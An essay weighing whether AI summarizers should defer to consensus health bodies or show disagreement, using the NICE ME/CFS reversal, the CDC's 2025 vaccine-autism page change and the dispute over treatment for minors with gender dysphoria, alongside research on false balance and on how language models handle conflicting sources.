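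In October 2021 NICE reversed its advice on ME/CFS. Under its new guideline, which isn't mandatory, clinicians should not offer programs based on fixed increases in activity, such as graded exercise therapy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The committee behind the guideline included people who had lived with the illness. According to a commentary for the health service, SPS's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, the committee found the evidence on treatments mixed and inconclusive, which matched its members' experience.

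The dispute continued after the reversal. *Graded exercise therapy 'should no longer be recommended for people with ME'* (Kirby, 2021) reported that NICE had planned to publish the guideline in August but delayed it after objections to its contents. A later critique, *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, calls the change a "U-turn" and disputes how NICE handled the evidence.

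Both sides rely on first-person reports. PACE measured fatigue and physical function with questionnaires that patients filled in themselves. The trial had a comparison group and a known number of patients, which posts and members' surveys lack. But the patients knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced their answers.

The trial and the reports of harm may also cover different people. PACE recruited from six hospital clinics, and patients too ill to leave their beds could hardly have taken part. Exercise that helps a milder case could harm someone that ill. This would not support the strongest claim, which Kirby attributes to campaigners, that graded exercise harms most people with the illness. Reports from people who chose to come forward cannot show that most patients are harmed, and PACE found nothing close to that rate among its own patients.

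The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the patients were right about how often exercise does harm, and no evidence about what causes ME/CFS. It also doesn't prove that doctors who recommended graded exercise after 2011 were prejudiced, since a randomized trial supported the treatment. It does show that patients had identified a real weakness in the official advice, because NICE came to share the charity's low opinion of the evidence 14 years later. A summary written in 2015 from the guideline and the trial alone would have given readers no hint of this weakness. The summary could have recommended the treatment, as NICE then did, while adding that some patients reported getting much worse and that a leading charity questioned the evidence.

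## The case for deferring to consensus bodies

A consensus body is an organization that issues a collective expert judgment. Examples include the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), health agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and medical societies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. A model defers to such a body when it states the body's judgment as the answer instead of reporting it as one opinion among several. Even though NICE took 14 years to withdraw its advice on graded exercise for ME/CFS, most people who ask a chatbot about an illness would probably want the answer to start from the advice of an organization like NICE, not from whichever pages a search happened to return.

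The argument for deferring has four premises:

1. Consensus bodies judge evidence better than a summarizer can.
2. A summarizer can tell which organizations these are.
3. Their judgment covers the question the user asked.
4. An error by a widely used model spreads far, so the model should rely on whoever is least likely to be wrong.

The fourth premise is the easiest to support. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* reports that about a third of American adults, close to 90 million people, say they used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. A model that misreads the evidence may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's mistake is limited to one practice. But if a model defers to a body that is wrong, that error spreads just as far, so the case for deference depends mostly on the other three premises.

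### How a non-expert can choose between experts

Can someone who knows little about a subject have good reason to trust one expert over another? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that this is sometimes possible. Goldman, a philosopher, defined an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputation for expertise is a separate matter, since people can be wrong about who has it. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

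- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of their competence, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or bias
- their track records

A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. This suggests that the first expert knows more, though Goldman warned that a polished speaker can create the same impression.

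Experts' interests are often easier for an outsider to detect than a bias their whole field shares, because the experts who might have pointed out the shared bias have it too. Goldman cited research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence of all. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something. Health bodies also make checkable predictions, for example that measles will return where vaccination rates fall.

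### When agreement counts

If ten health agencies say the same thing, that seems stronger than if one does. Goldman showed that it depends on how they came to agree. Suppose expert X accepts a claim H, and then expert Y accepts it as well. The strength of this evidence is a ratio that compares how likely the two opinions are if H is true with how likely they are if H is false:

[P(X accepts | H true) / P(X accepts | H false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, H false)]

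Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the first fraction is 4. Someone who started out undecided should now be 80% confident in H. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same opinion independently, the second fraction is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1 / 1, and confidence stays at 80%, no matter how many others do the same.

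Y only needs to be independent enough that it would sometimes have caught X's mistakes. If Y accepts 90% of the true claims that X accepts and 60% of the false ones, the second fraction is 1.5, and confidence rises to 86%.

Consensus bodies are usually only partly independent of one another. An agency that copies another's fact sheet adds no independent support, while one that runs its own review adds some, even though it draws on many of the same studies. The dependence is clearer among chatbots. If several of them defer to the same agency, a user who checks one against another gets the same opinion each time.

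### Can a model judge the evidence itself?

Goldman's layperson cannot follow the experts' technical arguments, but the best current models often can. They can read the studies behind a guideline, check the statistics and spot a weak design, so the first premise is weaker for them than it was for earlier models.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman's approach, describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assessing the issue yourself or assessing the experts. It considers the first very unpromising for laypeople because experts' training gives them a significant advantage. That reason applies less to a language model that has absorbed much of the same knowledge.

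Consensus bodies also have procedural advantages. A guideline committee can search for all the relevant research by a method fixed in advance, ask researchers for unpublished data, require members to declare their interests, and invite objections to a draft. A chatbot that answers in a few seconds has only the pages its search returned, and a skilled advocate may have written some of those. Deep research agents read far more, but outsiders can't object before the user gets the answer.

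Some invented numbers show what a model should do when its own reading conflicts with a body's verdict. Suppose that on a certain type of yes-or-no question the body is right 95% of the time and the model 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. The two will disagree in these cases:

body right, model wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

body wrong, model right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

When the body and the model disagree, the body is right in 0.095 / 0.140, or 68%, of cases. The model should still prefer the body's answer, but 68% is much lower than 95%, which is a reason to state the answer less firmly and tell the user about the contrary evidence. If the model were more accurate than the body, it should prefer its own reading. Nobody appears to have measured how often models are right when they disagree with consensus bodies, so the real numbers are unknown. Their errors are also probably related,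 because models learn from what these bodies publish.

Models that can read studies therefore still need to defer for the most part, but they can do so differently. Checking whether the studies a body cites support its statement is much easier than producing a better review. Goldman also recognized a weaker sense of "expert", which covers people who know the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it, even if their own answers to the main questions are wrong. A summarizer mainly needs this kind of expertise.

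### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

An organization's name is not always enough to identify it as a consensus body, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism shows. Until November 19, 2025, the page said studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. The new version says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because no research has ruled out a link with infant vaccines. *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, an article from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes both versions.

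Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, according to KFF Health News. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the health department made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Debra Houry, who had resigned as the agency's chief medical officer that August, told CIDRAP that CDC scientists were not involved. The department defended the new text to the Los Angeles Times (2025) as "gold standard, evidence-based science".

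CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* gives arguments that a model can check if it can read the research. The page treats the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) separately from those babies receive in their first year. For MMR, it acknowledges that official reviews found no association with autism and rated the strength of that evidence as high. For the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it cites a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. This is the page's best point, since researchers have studied some vaccines more than others.

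But too little research on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism. Studies of this kind can never exclude every possible effect, so by the page's standard nobody could say that anything is safe. Two of its other arguments are weaker still:

- The page says that health authorities "ignored" studies supporting a link. Yet further down it explains that the Institute of Medicine considered the one such study it found on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, and discounted it because it had no unvaccinated comparison group and relied on a passive reporting system.
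- The page cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminum in vaccines. It then picks out a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years from the study's supplement. A study that compares many diagnoses and subgroups will usually turn up a few such differences by chance.

Other bodies rejected the new text almost at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said there was no link between vaccines and autism. CIDRAP reported 40 high-quality studies since 1998, from seven countries and covering 5.6 million people. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Response to CDC’s Stance on Vaccines and Autism* (2025) called the suggestion of a link "dangerous and irresponsible". The Coalition of Autism Scientists and the Autism Science Foundation also objected, according to The Transmitter.

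The World Health Organization's (WHO) response is stronger evidence because it came from a review. CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* reports that the WHO's vaccine safety committee met on November 27, considered 31 primary studies and found no causal association. The committee had reached the same conclusion several times between 2002 and 2012, according to the WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

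By Goldman's criteria, the only remaining reasons to trust the CDC were its credentials and track record, and even those belonged to scientists who had no part in the new text. The text's arguments were poor, and other experts disagreed with it. Kennedy had also founded Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, which was a clear sign of bias. A model that deferred to the CDC by name would have changed its answer overnight, although the evidence had not changed. Models' tendency to favor government sources makes this mistake more likely.

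The page is also a problem for systems that retrieve short passages. At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy not to remove the CDC's statements that vaccines do not cause autism. The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk, but the text below contradicts it. One system could retrieve the heading and another the text, and both could cite the CDC for opposite answers.

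Nobody appears to have published an audit of how chatbots answered questions about vaccines and autism after the change. A good audit would ask the same questions with web search on and off, because a model trained before November 2025 would have learned the old wording and might find the new wording only by searching. It would also record whether answers that mentioned the new page identified who had ordered the change.

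The evidence of the new text's effect on people is better. In a 2026 study in *Science*, 2,989 American adults each read the old statement, the new one or neither. Those who read the new one considered vaccines riskier, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to conspiracy-based reasoning, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The new text also made people less willing to get vaccinated, according to a University of Erfurt release, though people who report less willingness in an online study may still get vaccinated.

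The participants read the CDC's statement directly, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a chatbot summarizes it. A summary might weaken the effect by adding other bodies' objections, or strengthen it by repeating the claim without them. Many people could be open to persuasion either way. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, and that most people were unsure about the myth rather than convinced by it.

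By summer 2026 the main claim was still in place. In July the CDC added a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a "sign of good faith", according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. On August 10, President Trump, who had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, ordered a reduction in the number recommended. A week later, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research program had produced no evidence of a link.

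In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026), many pediatricians said they could no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and some were writing their own. The public is divided. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 16% of Americans were very confident in the CDC's information on vaccine safety and effectiveness, and another 36% were somewhat confident.

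### When consensus bodies disagree

In the case of the CDC's page, one office disagreed with nearly everyone else. Medical treatment for minors with gender dysphoria is a harder case because several bodies have reviewed it and reached different positions. Gender dysphoria is distress that arises when a person's gender identity doesn't match their sex. Doctors have treated some adolescents who have it with puberty blockers, which pause puberty, and later with hormones such as testosterone or estrogen.

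England's health service commissioned a review from Hilary Cass, a pediatrician. The Cass Review's final report, published in 2024, found weak evidence for treating gender dysphoria in young people with puberty blockers or hormones. It advised doctors to prescribe blockers for this purpose only in research, and to use extreme caution in giving hormones to anyone under 18. NHS England stopped routinely prescribing blockers for gender dysphoria that year.

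The US Department of Health and Human Services takes a more restrictive position. Its review, published in May 2025 and revised that November, judged the evidence of benefit very uncertain, emphasized risks such as infertility, and favored psychotherapy. In December 2025, Kennedy declared that blockers, hormones and surgery for minors with gender dysphoria do not meet professional standards of care.

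Leading American medical societies have supported access to puberty blockers and hormones for adolescents after careful individual assessment. The Endocrine Society recommended this in its 2017 guideline. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its similar policy in 2023 while commissioning a systematic review of the evidence. The professional bodies are less united on surgery. In February 2026, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised its members to delay surgery until patients are at least 19.

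The dispute is partly about facts, such as how much the treatments improve mental health and how many patients later regret them. The bodies are closer on the quality of the research, since even the Endocrine Society's guideline graded much of its evidence as low quality. They differ more over what doctors should do until the evidence improves. Supporters of access argue that waiting also has permanent effects, because puberty changes the body, and that randomized trials would be hard to run ethically. Supporters of restriction argue that minors should not receive treatments with lasting effects while the benefits remain so uncertain.

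Goldman's criteria don't settle which side to defer to here. The federal review followed a presidential order that had already condemned the treatments, while the medical societies' members include doctors who provide them. Cass had not worked in gender medicine, which supporters saw as independence and critics as a lack of expertise. Counting the bodies on each side doesn't help much either, because neither side's documents are all independent of one another. The federal review drew on the Cass Review and other existing reviews, and the guidelines that support treatment have drawn on one another.

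If a model simply deferred to "the experts", its answer would depend on which body its search returned first. It might tell one user that a treatment is established care and another that the same treatment is unsafe, citing an official body each time.

### Where a body's expertise ends

Even a united and well-informed body may not be an authority on the question a user asked. By Goldman's definition, experts know many truths about their own field. A vaccine committee's field includes whether a vaccine causes autism, but not how bad it would be for a child to be autistic. Sam Brandsen, an autistic researcher with an autistic son, told CIDRAP that vaccines do not, in Brandsen's view, cause autism. Even if they did, Brandsen would rather have an autistic child protected from deadly diseases than withhold vaccines out of fear of autistic traits, and no clinical trial could show that this preference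 is mistaken.

Official recommendations often combine a finding with a value judgment. "Clinicians should not offer this treatment" may rest on a finding that the evidence of benefit is weak and a judgment that weak evidence does not justify the risk. A patient with few other options might accept the finding and still want to take the risk. A summary can state the finding as fact, on the body's authority, and attribute the recommendation: "The evidence of benefit is weak, and NICE advises doctors not to offer the treatment."

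There is also some reason to defer on values. Guideline committees often include patients and consult the public, and a health service has to decide which treatments to pay for. This gives a body the authority to set its own policy, and a summary should state that policy accurately. But the body's values aren't necessarily right for every patient.

The same limit applies to terminology. The publisher of a diagnostic manual can set the criteria for a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder, but it has no special knowledge of what autistic adults want to be called. In gender medicine, official terms already imply a judgment. The US health department has referred to "sex-rejecting procedures", and the medical societies refer to "gender-affirming care". A model that used either term would adopt its framing before reporting any evidence. "Puberty blockers and hormones" is a neutral name for the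 treatments.

### Deferring to convergence

Defenders of deference can accept these objections and change what the model defers to. Their best reply is that a model should follow the convergence of many independent bodies and the evidence they cite, not the latest statement from one office. In practice, the model would have to check several things before it stated a body's view as fact:

- whether other bodies that have reviewed the question agree
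- whether those bodies could have disagreed, or merely repeat one another or answer to the same official
- whether the studies they cite support what they say
- whether the question is one that evidence can answer

On vaccines and autism, the rule would have left the answer unchanged after November 19, 2025. The WHO committee, pediatricians and microbiologists, in different organizations and in the committee's case after its own review, all rejected a link, and the studies supported them. If Kennedy had ordered the same text onto the websites of other agencies in his department, it would still have counted as one opinion. The model need not hide the dispute from someone who has read the CDC's page. It could answer:

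> Vaccines do not cause autism. Large studies in several countries have found no link. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has said that a link has not been ruled out. But the health secretary ordered that change, and the WHO's vaccine safety committee and the main American pediatric society reject it.

On gender dysphoria, the rule would let a model say with some confidence that evidence on the long-term outcomes of blockers and hormones for minors is limited, because bodies on both sides accept this. The model could not say that experts have settled whether minors should receive these treatments, and would instead give each position with its date and country, because a family in England needs to know what the English health service offers, whatever an American medical society recommends.

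The rule gives consensus bodies no special authority over values or terminology. A model could cite an official review for the share of autistic adults who are out of work, but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether they call themselves "autistic" or "people with autism".

The rule would have helped people with ME/CFS less in 2015, when official English advice and a large trial both favored graded exercise. Checking the cited evidence might have revealed the weaknesses that the critics later described, but a model that only counted how many bodies held each position would have missed them. More generally, the rule is slow to follow the first body that corrects a shared mistake, because at first that body looks just like one that has made a mistake of its own.

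Deferring to consensus bodies also requires someone to decide whether a small specialist society counts as much as the WHO, and whether two reviews of the same 31 studies are one opinion or two. Goldman's formula shows what to look for, but the probabilities in it are guesses. Almost any reasonable guesses give the same answer on vaccines and autism, but on gender medicine the answer depends on which guesses are used.

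## The case for showing disagreement

Deferring to consensus bodies gives a firm answer on vaccines and autism, but not on whether minors with gender dysphoria should receive hormones, because the bodies themselves are divided. A model can instead tell readers that people disagree and what each side thinks. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Readers are entitled to know about a dispute that bears on a decision they have to make.
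2. A summarizer that hides the dispute becomes a party to it.
3. Readers can use the information.

The claim that readers are entitled to know about disagreement is plausible because they bear the consequences. A person with ME/CFS who started graded exercise in 2015 would have been the one to suffer if it went wrong, so they had good reason to want to know about the charity's doubts. Readers aren't entitled to hear about every disagreement, though. Someone who asks for a clinic's opening hours doesn't need to know that experts dispute its methods.

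When a language model states a contested claim in its own voice, it takes a side, and which side can depend on the model. In *MillStone* (2025), researchers asked language models for their positions on about 107 controversial issues without giving them any arguments. On 12 of the issues, the two models furthest apart differed by more than 80 percentage points. Models may give less one-sided answers when asked for a summary than when asked for a position. Still, two people who use different chatbots could each get only one side of such an issue and never learn that the other exists.

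Experiments can test whether readers can use the information. The main reason for doubt is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

### False balance

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of false balance in the press, examined a sample of 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. In the sample, 340 articles dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming. About 53% of those gave roughly equal attention to the scientific view that it does and to the view that natural variation alone explains warming. Another 35% reported both views but emphasized the human contribution, 6% emphasized doubts about it, and 6% presented only the scientific view.

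In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasized the human contribution to global warming. Balanced articles became the norm in 1990, even though scientists were growing more confident about that contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of influential skeptics.

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the articles in the 35% group came closest to the scientific discussion, and those articles also mentioned the skeptics, so the study is not an argument for leaving out dissent.

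Their second finding is weaker. Of 367 articles about what to do, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They also count this as bias, because scientists had called for mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, objects that they confuse what the science says with what ought to be done. The criticism is fair, because scientists can establish what warming will do, but the case for mandatory limits also depends on costs and values. An article may need to state the cause of warming firmly while treating the policy response as open to debate.

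Counting articles also doesn't show that anyone was misled. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) points out that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus.

In one experiment in Koehler's (2016) *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 402 Americans each saw a statement about economics and a table showing what share of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was divided on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

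The comments added nothing to what the table showed about the level of agreement. One question, for instance, asked how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion, which anyone could work out from the table:

carbon tax: 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.87

minimum wage: 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36² = 0.35

Even so, people who read the comments distinguished less clearly between the near-unanimous statements and the divided ones. When nearly all the economists agreed, these readers saw less agreement and were less inclined to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements.

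Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated its overall score. Adding excerpts from the best and the worst review made them distinguish less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films, even though Koehler had told them how the excerpts were chosen. The effects were small to medium, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the experiment where participants had to rate each excerpt, so quotations may distort readers' judgment more when readers pay more attention to them.

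None of these experiments was about health, and they measured what people thought the experts believed, not what people believed themselves. But Koehler also reviews earlier experiments on vaccines and autism, in which falsely balanced articles made readers think experts disagreed more and were less certain.

Stating the consensus helps. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasized broad expert agreement. Koehler's results suggest that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the paired comments still affected participants who had exact figures.

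Readers can therefore use information about a dispute, but its presentation matters. When one side has nearly all the evidence, a summary should make that clear and explain why, rather than quote one person from each side. Figures that count ordinary people instead of experts can pull readers toward the majority, as percentages did in the experiment on summaries of online discussions.

Models don't necessarily drift into false balance when a user is skeptical. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how skeptical the user sounded. In single exchanges about climate, none of the models fell into false balance. Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly skeptical, but on vaccine myths its assertions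 became slightly weaker. After five increasingly skeptical messages about climate, it stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. These models are far behind current ones, so the results mainly show that a model can resist false balance on one subject and not on another.

### Due weight and attribution

Wikipedia's volunteers have been summarizing disputes for more than twenty years. One of their rules against false balance is due weight, which means giving each position space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. A position that almost no reliable source takes seriously gets little space or none.

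The other rule is to attribute opinions to the people who hold them. Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to assert facts, including facts about opinions, but not the opinions themselves. Writing "Autism is a disorder" takes a side, so an editor could instead write "Diagnostic manuals classify autism as a disorder, and many autistic people reject that description," which states two facts that both sides can accept. Editors should also avoid presenting a settled fact as somebody's opinion. "According to the WHO, vaccines do not cause autism" is true, but it suggests that others have good reason to think otherwise.

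Attribution and due weight are both necessary. An article that only followed the attribution rule could consist of nonsense correctly credited to the people who believe it, and due weight alone wouldn't stop an article from stating the majority's value judgments as facts.

Wikipedia's rules on sources are stricter for medicine. Its guideline *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)* requires secondary sources, ideally systematic reviews, for all biomedical information. Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, a training page for students who edit Wikipedia, advises them to avoid nearly all individual studies, popular press articles and blogs. It also tells them to avoid sources in which authors document their own experiences. The medical rules apply to single statements as well as whole articles. According to Wiki Education's *When do these MEDRS guidelines apply?*, they cover any statement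 that someone could use to draw conclusions about their own physical or mental health.

Of the three invented passages on adult autism, only the manual's could meet this standard. An editor who wanted to write that office noise exhausts autistic adults would need to cite a review of research rather than an autistic person's post. But the medical rule doesn't cover what autistic people want to be called or why some reject the word "disorder", so an editor can cite what autistic people have published on those subjects under the ordinary rules.

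The medical rule applies even when a patient is the best authority on a claim. The ME/CFS patient's account of how a shower affects her would count only after researchers had collected many similar accounts and a reviewer had summarized their studies.

Due weight also depends on an earlier decision about which sources are reliable. Suppose the literature on autistic adults at work consists of 12 clinical reviews, four magazine features and four books by autistic authors, and only the books put the main blame on the workplace. The share due to that view is then:

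| Sources counted as reliable | Share for the view that blames the workplace |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 4/20 = 20% |
| Reviews and books | 4/16 = 25% |
| Reviews only | 0/12 = 0% |

An editor could apply the rule perfectly in all three cases, but the rule only shifts the dispute from how much space a view deserves to which sources count. A list of reliable sources can also go out of date, as the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines showed.

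On medical facts, due weight is close to deferring to consensus bodies, because those bodies write or commission many of the best sources. So it would have been just as slow to change on graded exercise. But it can preserve some of a minority's case that simple deference would drop.

### Matching the answer to the conflict

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that how a model should answer depends on why its sources differ, because always listing the different views would create false balance and always picking a winner would hide real disputes. They took 458 questions, retrieved about nine search results for each, and had annotators sort the questions into five types.

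| Relation between the sources | Questions | Answer it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer, without alternatives or doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | One account that combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate |
| Outdated information | 62 | The latest answer, perhaps with a note on older ones |
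| Misinformation | 5 | The correct answer, ignoring the false source |

Information is complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of it. The three passages on adult autism meet this test, so summarizing them as "Clinicians blame genes, while autistic people blame offices" would invent a conflict. But the sources do conflict on whether autism is a disorder, and a model asked that question should describe the debate. The claim that vaccines cause autism is misinformation, and NICE's 2007 advice on graded exercise for ME/CFS is now outdated.

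With an ordinary prompt, models gave the right kind of answer 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. When the researchers told them the correct type, scores rose by an average of 24 percentage points, to between 87.6% and 90.6%. When the models had to identify the type themselves before answering, the average gain was only 9 points, partly because they often misidentified it. The best model was correct 65.3% of the time.

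The gains came mostly from genuine disagreements, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode show.

| Relation between the sources | Ordinary prompt | Model identifies the type | Model is told the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

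Without help, the model described a real dispute properly in little more than a third of cases. It typically erred by giving only one view or by strongly favoring one of several. Having it identify the type of case first doubled the score but made its answers slightly worse where the sources agreed.

The 24-point gain may overstate how much the answers improved. A second model judged each answer by the rule for its type, so telling the first model the type also told it what the judge would reward. The judge matched human decisions in 89% of the cases checked. The results are weak evidence about misinformation because only five examples involved it. Cattan and colleagues also left out harmful or hateful content, which matters for stigmatized subjects. The models they tested are well behind current ones.

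Training can make the extra help less necessary. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to judge each document, identify the type of conflict and only then answer. After training, supplying the correct type raised the models' scores for giving the right kind of answer by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models improved most clearly at recognizing when the documents were insufficient for any answer. The evidence on handling conflicts is less certain, because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of 0.41).

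### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

An ordinary accuracy check passes a claim if any source supports it, even if another source contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure that also registers the contradiction. A model splits an answer into single claims and compares each claim with each document, which can support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The researchers calculate two scores:

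CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of (contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents))

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model has four documents on ME/CFS, and three of them say that graded exercise helps while the fourth says that it harms. The answer makes two claims, that the illness causes severe fatigue, which all four documents support, and that graded exercise helps. Then

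CS-C = 1/2 = 0.5

CS-R = (0/4 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.125

If the answer instead says that some sources report benefits from graded exercise and others report harm, both scores fall to 0, because a document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.

The method correctly judged whether a claim was in conflict on 93% of 2,293 test items. Liu and colleagues then had three models write three-paragraph reports from web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions. Some prompts didn't mention disagreement, some briefly asked for caution and balance, and some gave detailed rules for hedging, attributing claims and pointing out conflicts.

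| Model | CS-C, plain prompt | CS-C, brief request for balance | CS-C, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims were in conflict under every prompt. The brief request helped slightly, but Qwen3's reports scored worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

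Some of this may reflect a flaw in the measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed rules lead a model to write "A reports this" and "B reports that" as separate claims, each of which commits to one side and counts as a conflict. Wikipedia asks for this kind of attribution, so a report could become fairer without scoring any better.

The measure also treats all sources as equally reliable, so it can reward false balance. Suppose nine retrieved pages say that vaccines do not cause autism and one says they do. "Vaccines do not cause autism" then counts as a claim in conflict. "Experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" might not, because both groups of pages could count as partially supporting it. The score can't distinguish this false balance from a hedge that is warranted. Liu and colleagues describe a case where a hedge was missing. When asked whether we should all get vaccinated,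 Perplexity strongly recommended it for everyone without mentioning people who have medical reasons not to.

Disagreement works better as a reason for a model to reconsider its answer. When Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims conflicted and let them answer again, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But in one case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it.

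Other methods treat disagreement between passages as uncertainty in the answer. For example, *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts the conflict into a score that determines whether the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

### Objections to showing disagreement

Even a short summary often has room to mention a dispute. For graded exercise in 2015, 14 words would have been enough: "but some patients report getting much worse, and a leading charity doubts the evidence." This doesn't set out the charity's case, but it gives readers something to ask about, and chatbot users can ask at once. Settled questions need no such clause, which leaves more room for the disputed ones.

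If a subject involves more disputes than a summary can mention, the summary should keep the ones most likely to change what the reader does. Coverage measures can't identify these because they don't account for what is at stake for the reader. Entman's point about scattered contrary facts implies that a brief warning is easy to miss, so a dispute that could lead to serious harm belongs near the start.

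A list of views can itself stigmatize people. "Some employers consider autistic people unreliable, while others value their attention to detail" presents a prejudice as one side of a reasonable debate, and even the favorable side is a stereotype. Models sometimes give such lists on sensitive subjects. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that models asked for a yes or no sometimes gave balanced answers instead, most clearly on LGBT rights and abortion. These made up no more than 11% of answers on any topic, and the researchers didn't test how they affect the people concerned.

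Showing disagreement doesn't require treating every opinion as an answer to the question. A summary can report prejudice as something that happens to people: "Some autistic adults lose jobs because employers assume they are unreliable." A summary about hormones for minors can explain why health bodies disagree about the treatment without presenting transgender people's existence as a matter of debate. Some people will find even the medical dispute demeaning, but a family deciding about treatment needs to know about it, and leaving it out would not protect them.

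The most difficult objection is that deciding which disputes are live is itself framing. Anyone who calls a question open or settled is telling readers how to judge it, and interested parties know this. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 plan by industry opponents of action on climate change, which proposed a $600,000 media budget and measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A model that judged whether a dispute was live by how often people wrote about it would have helped the plan succeed.

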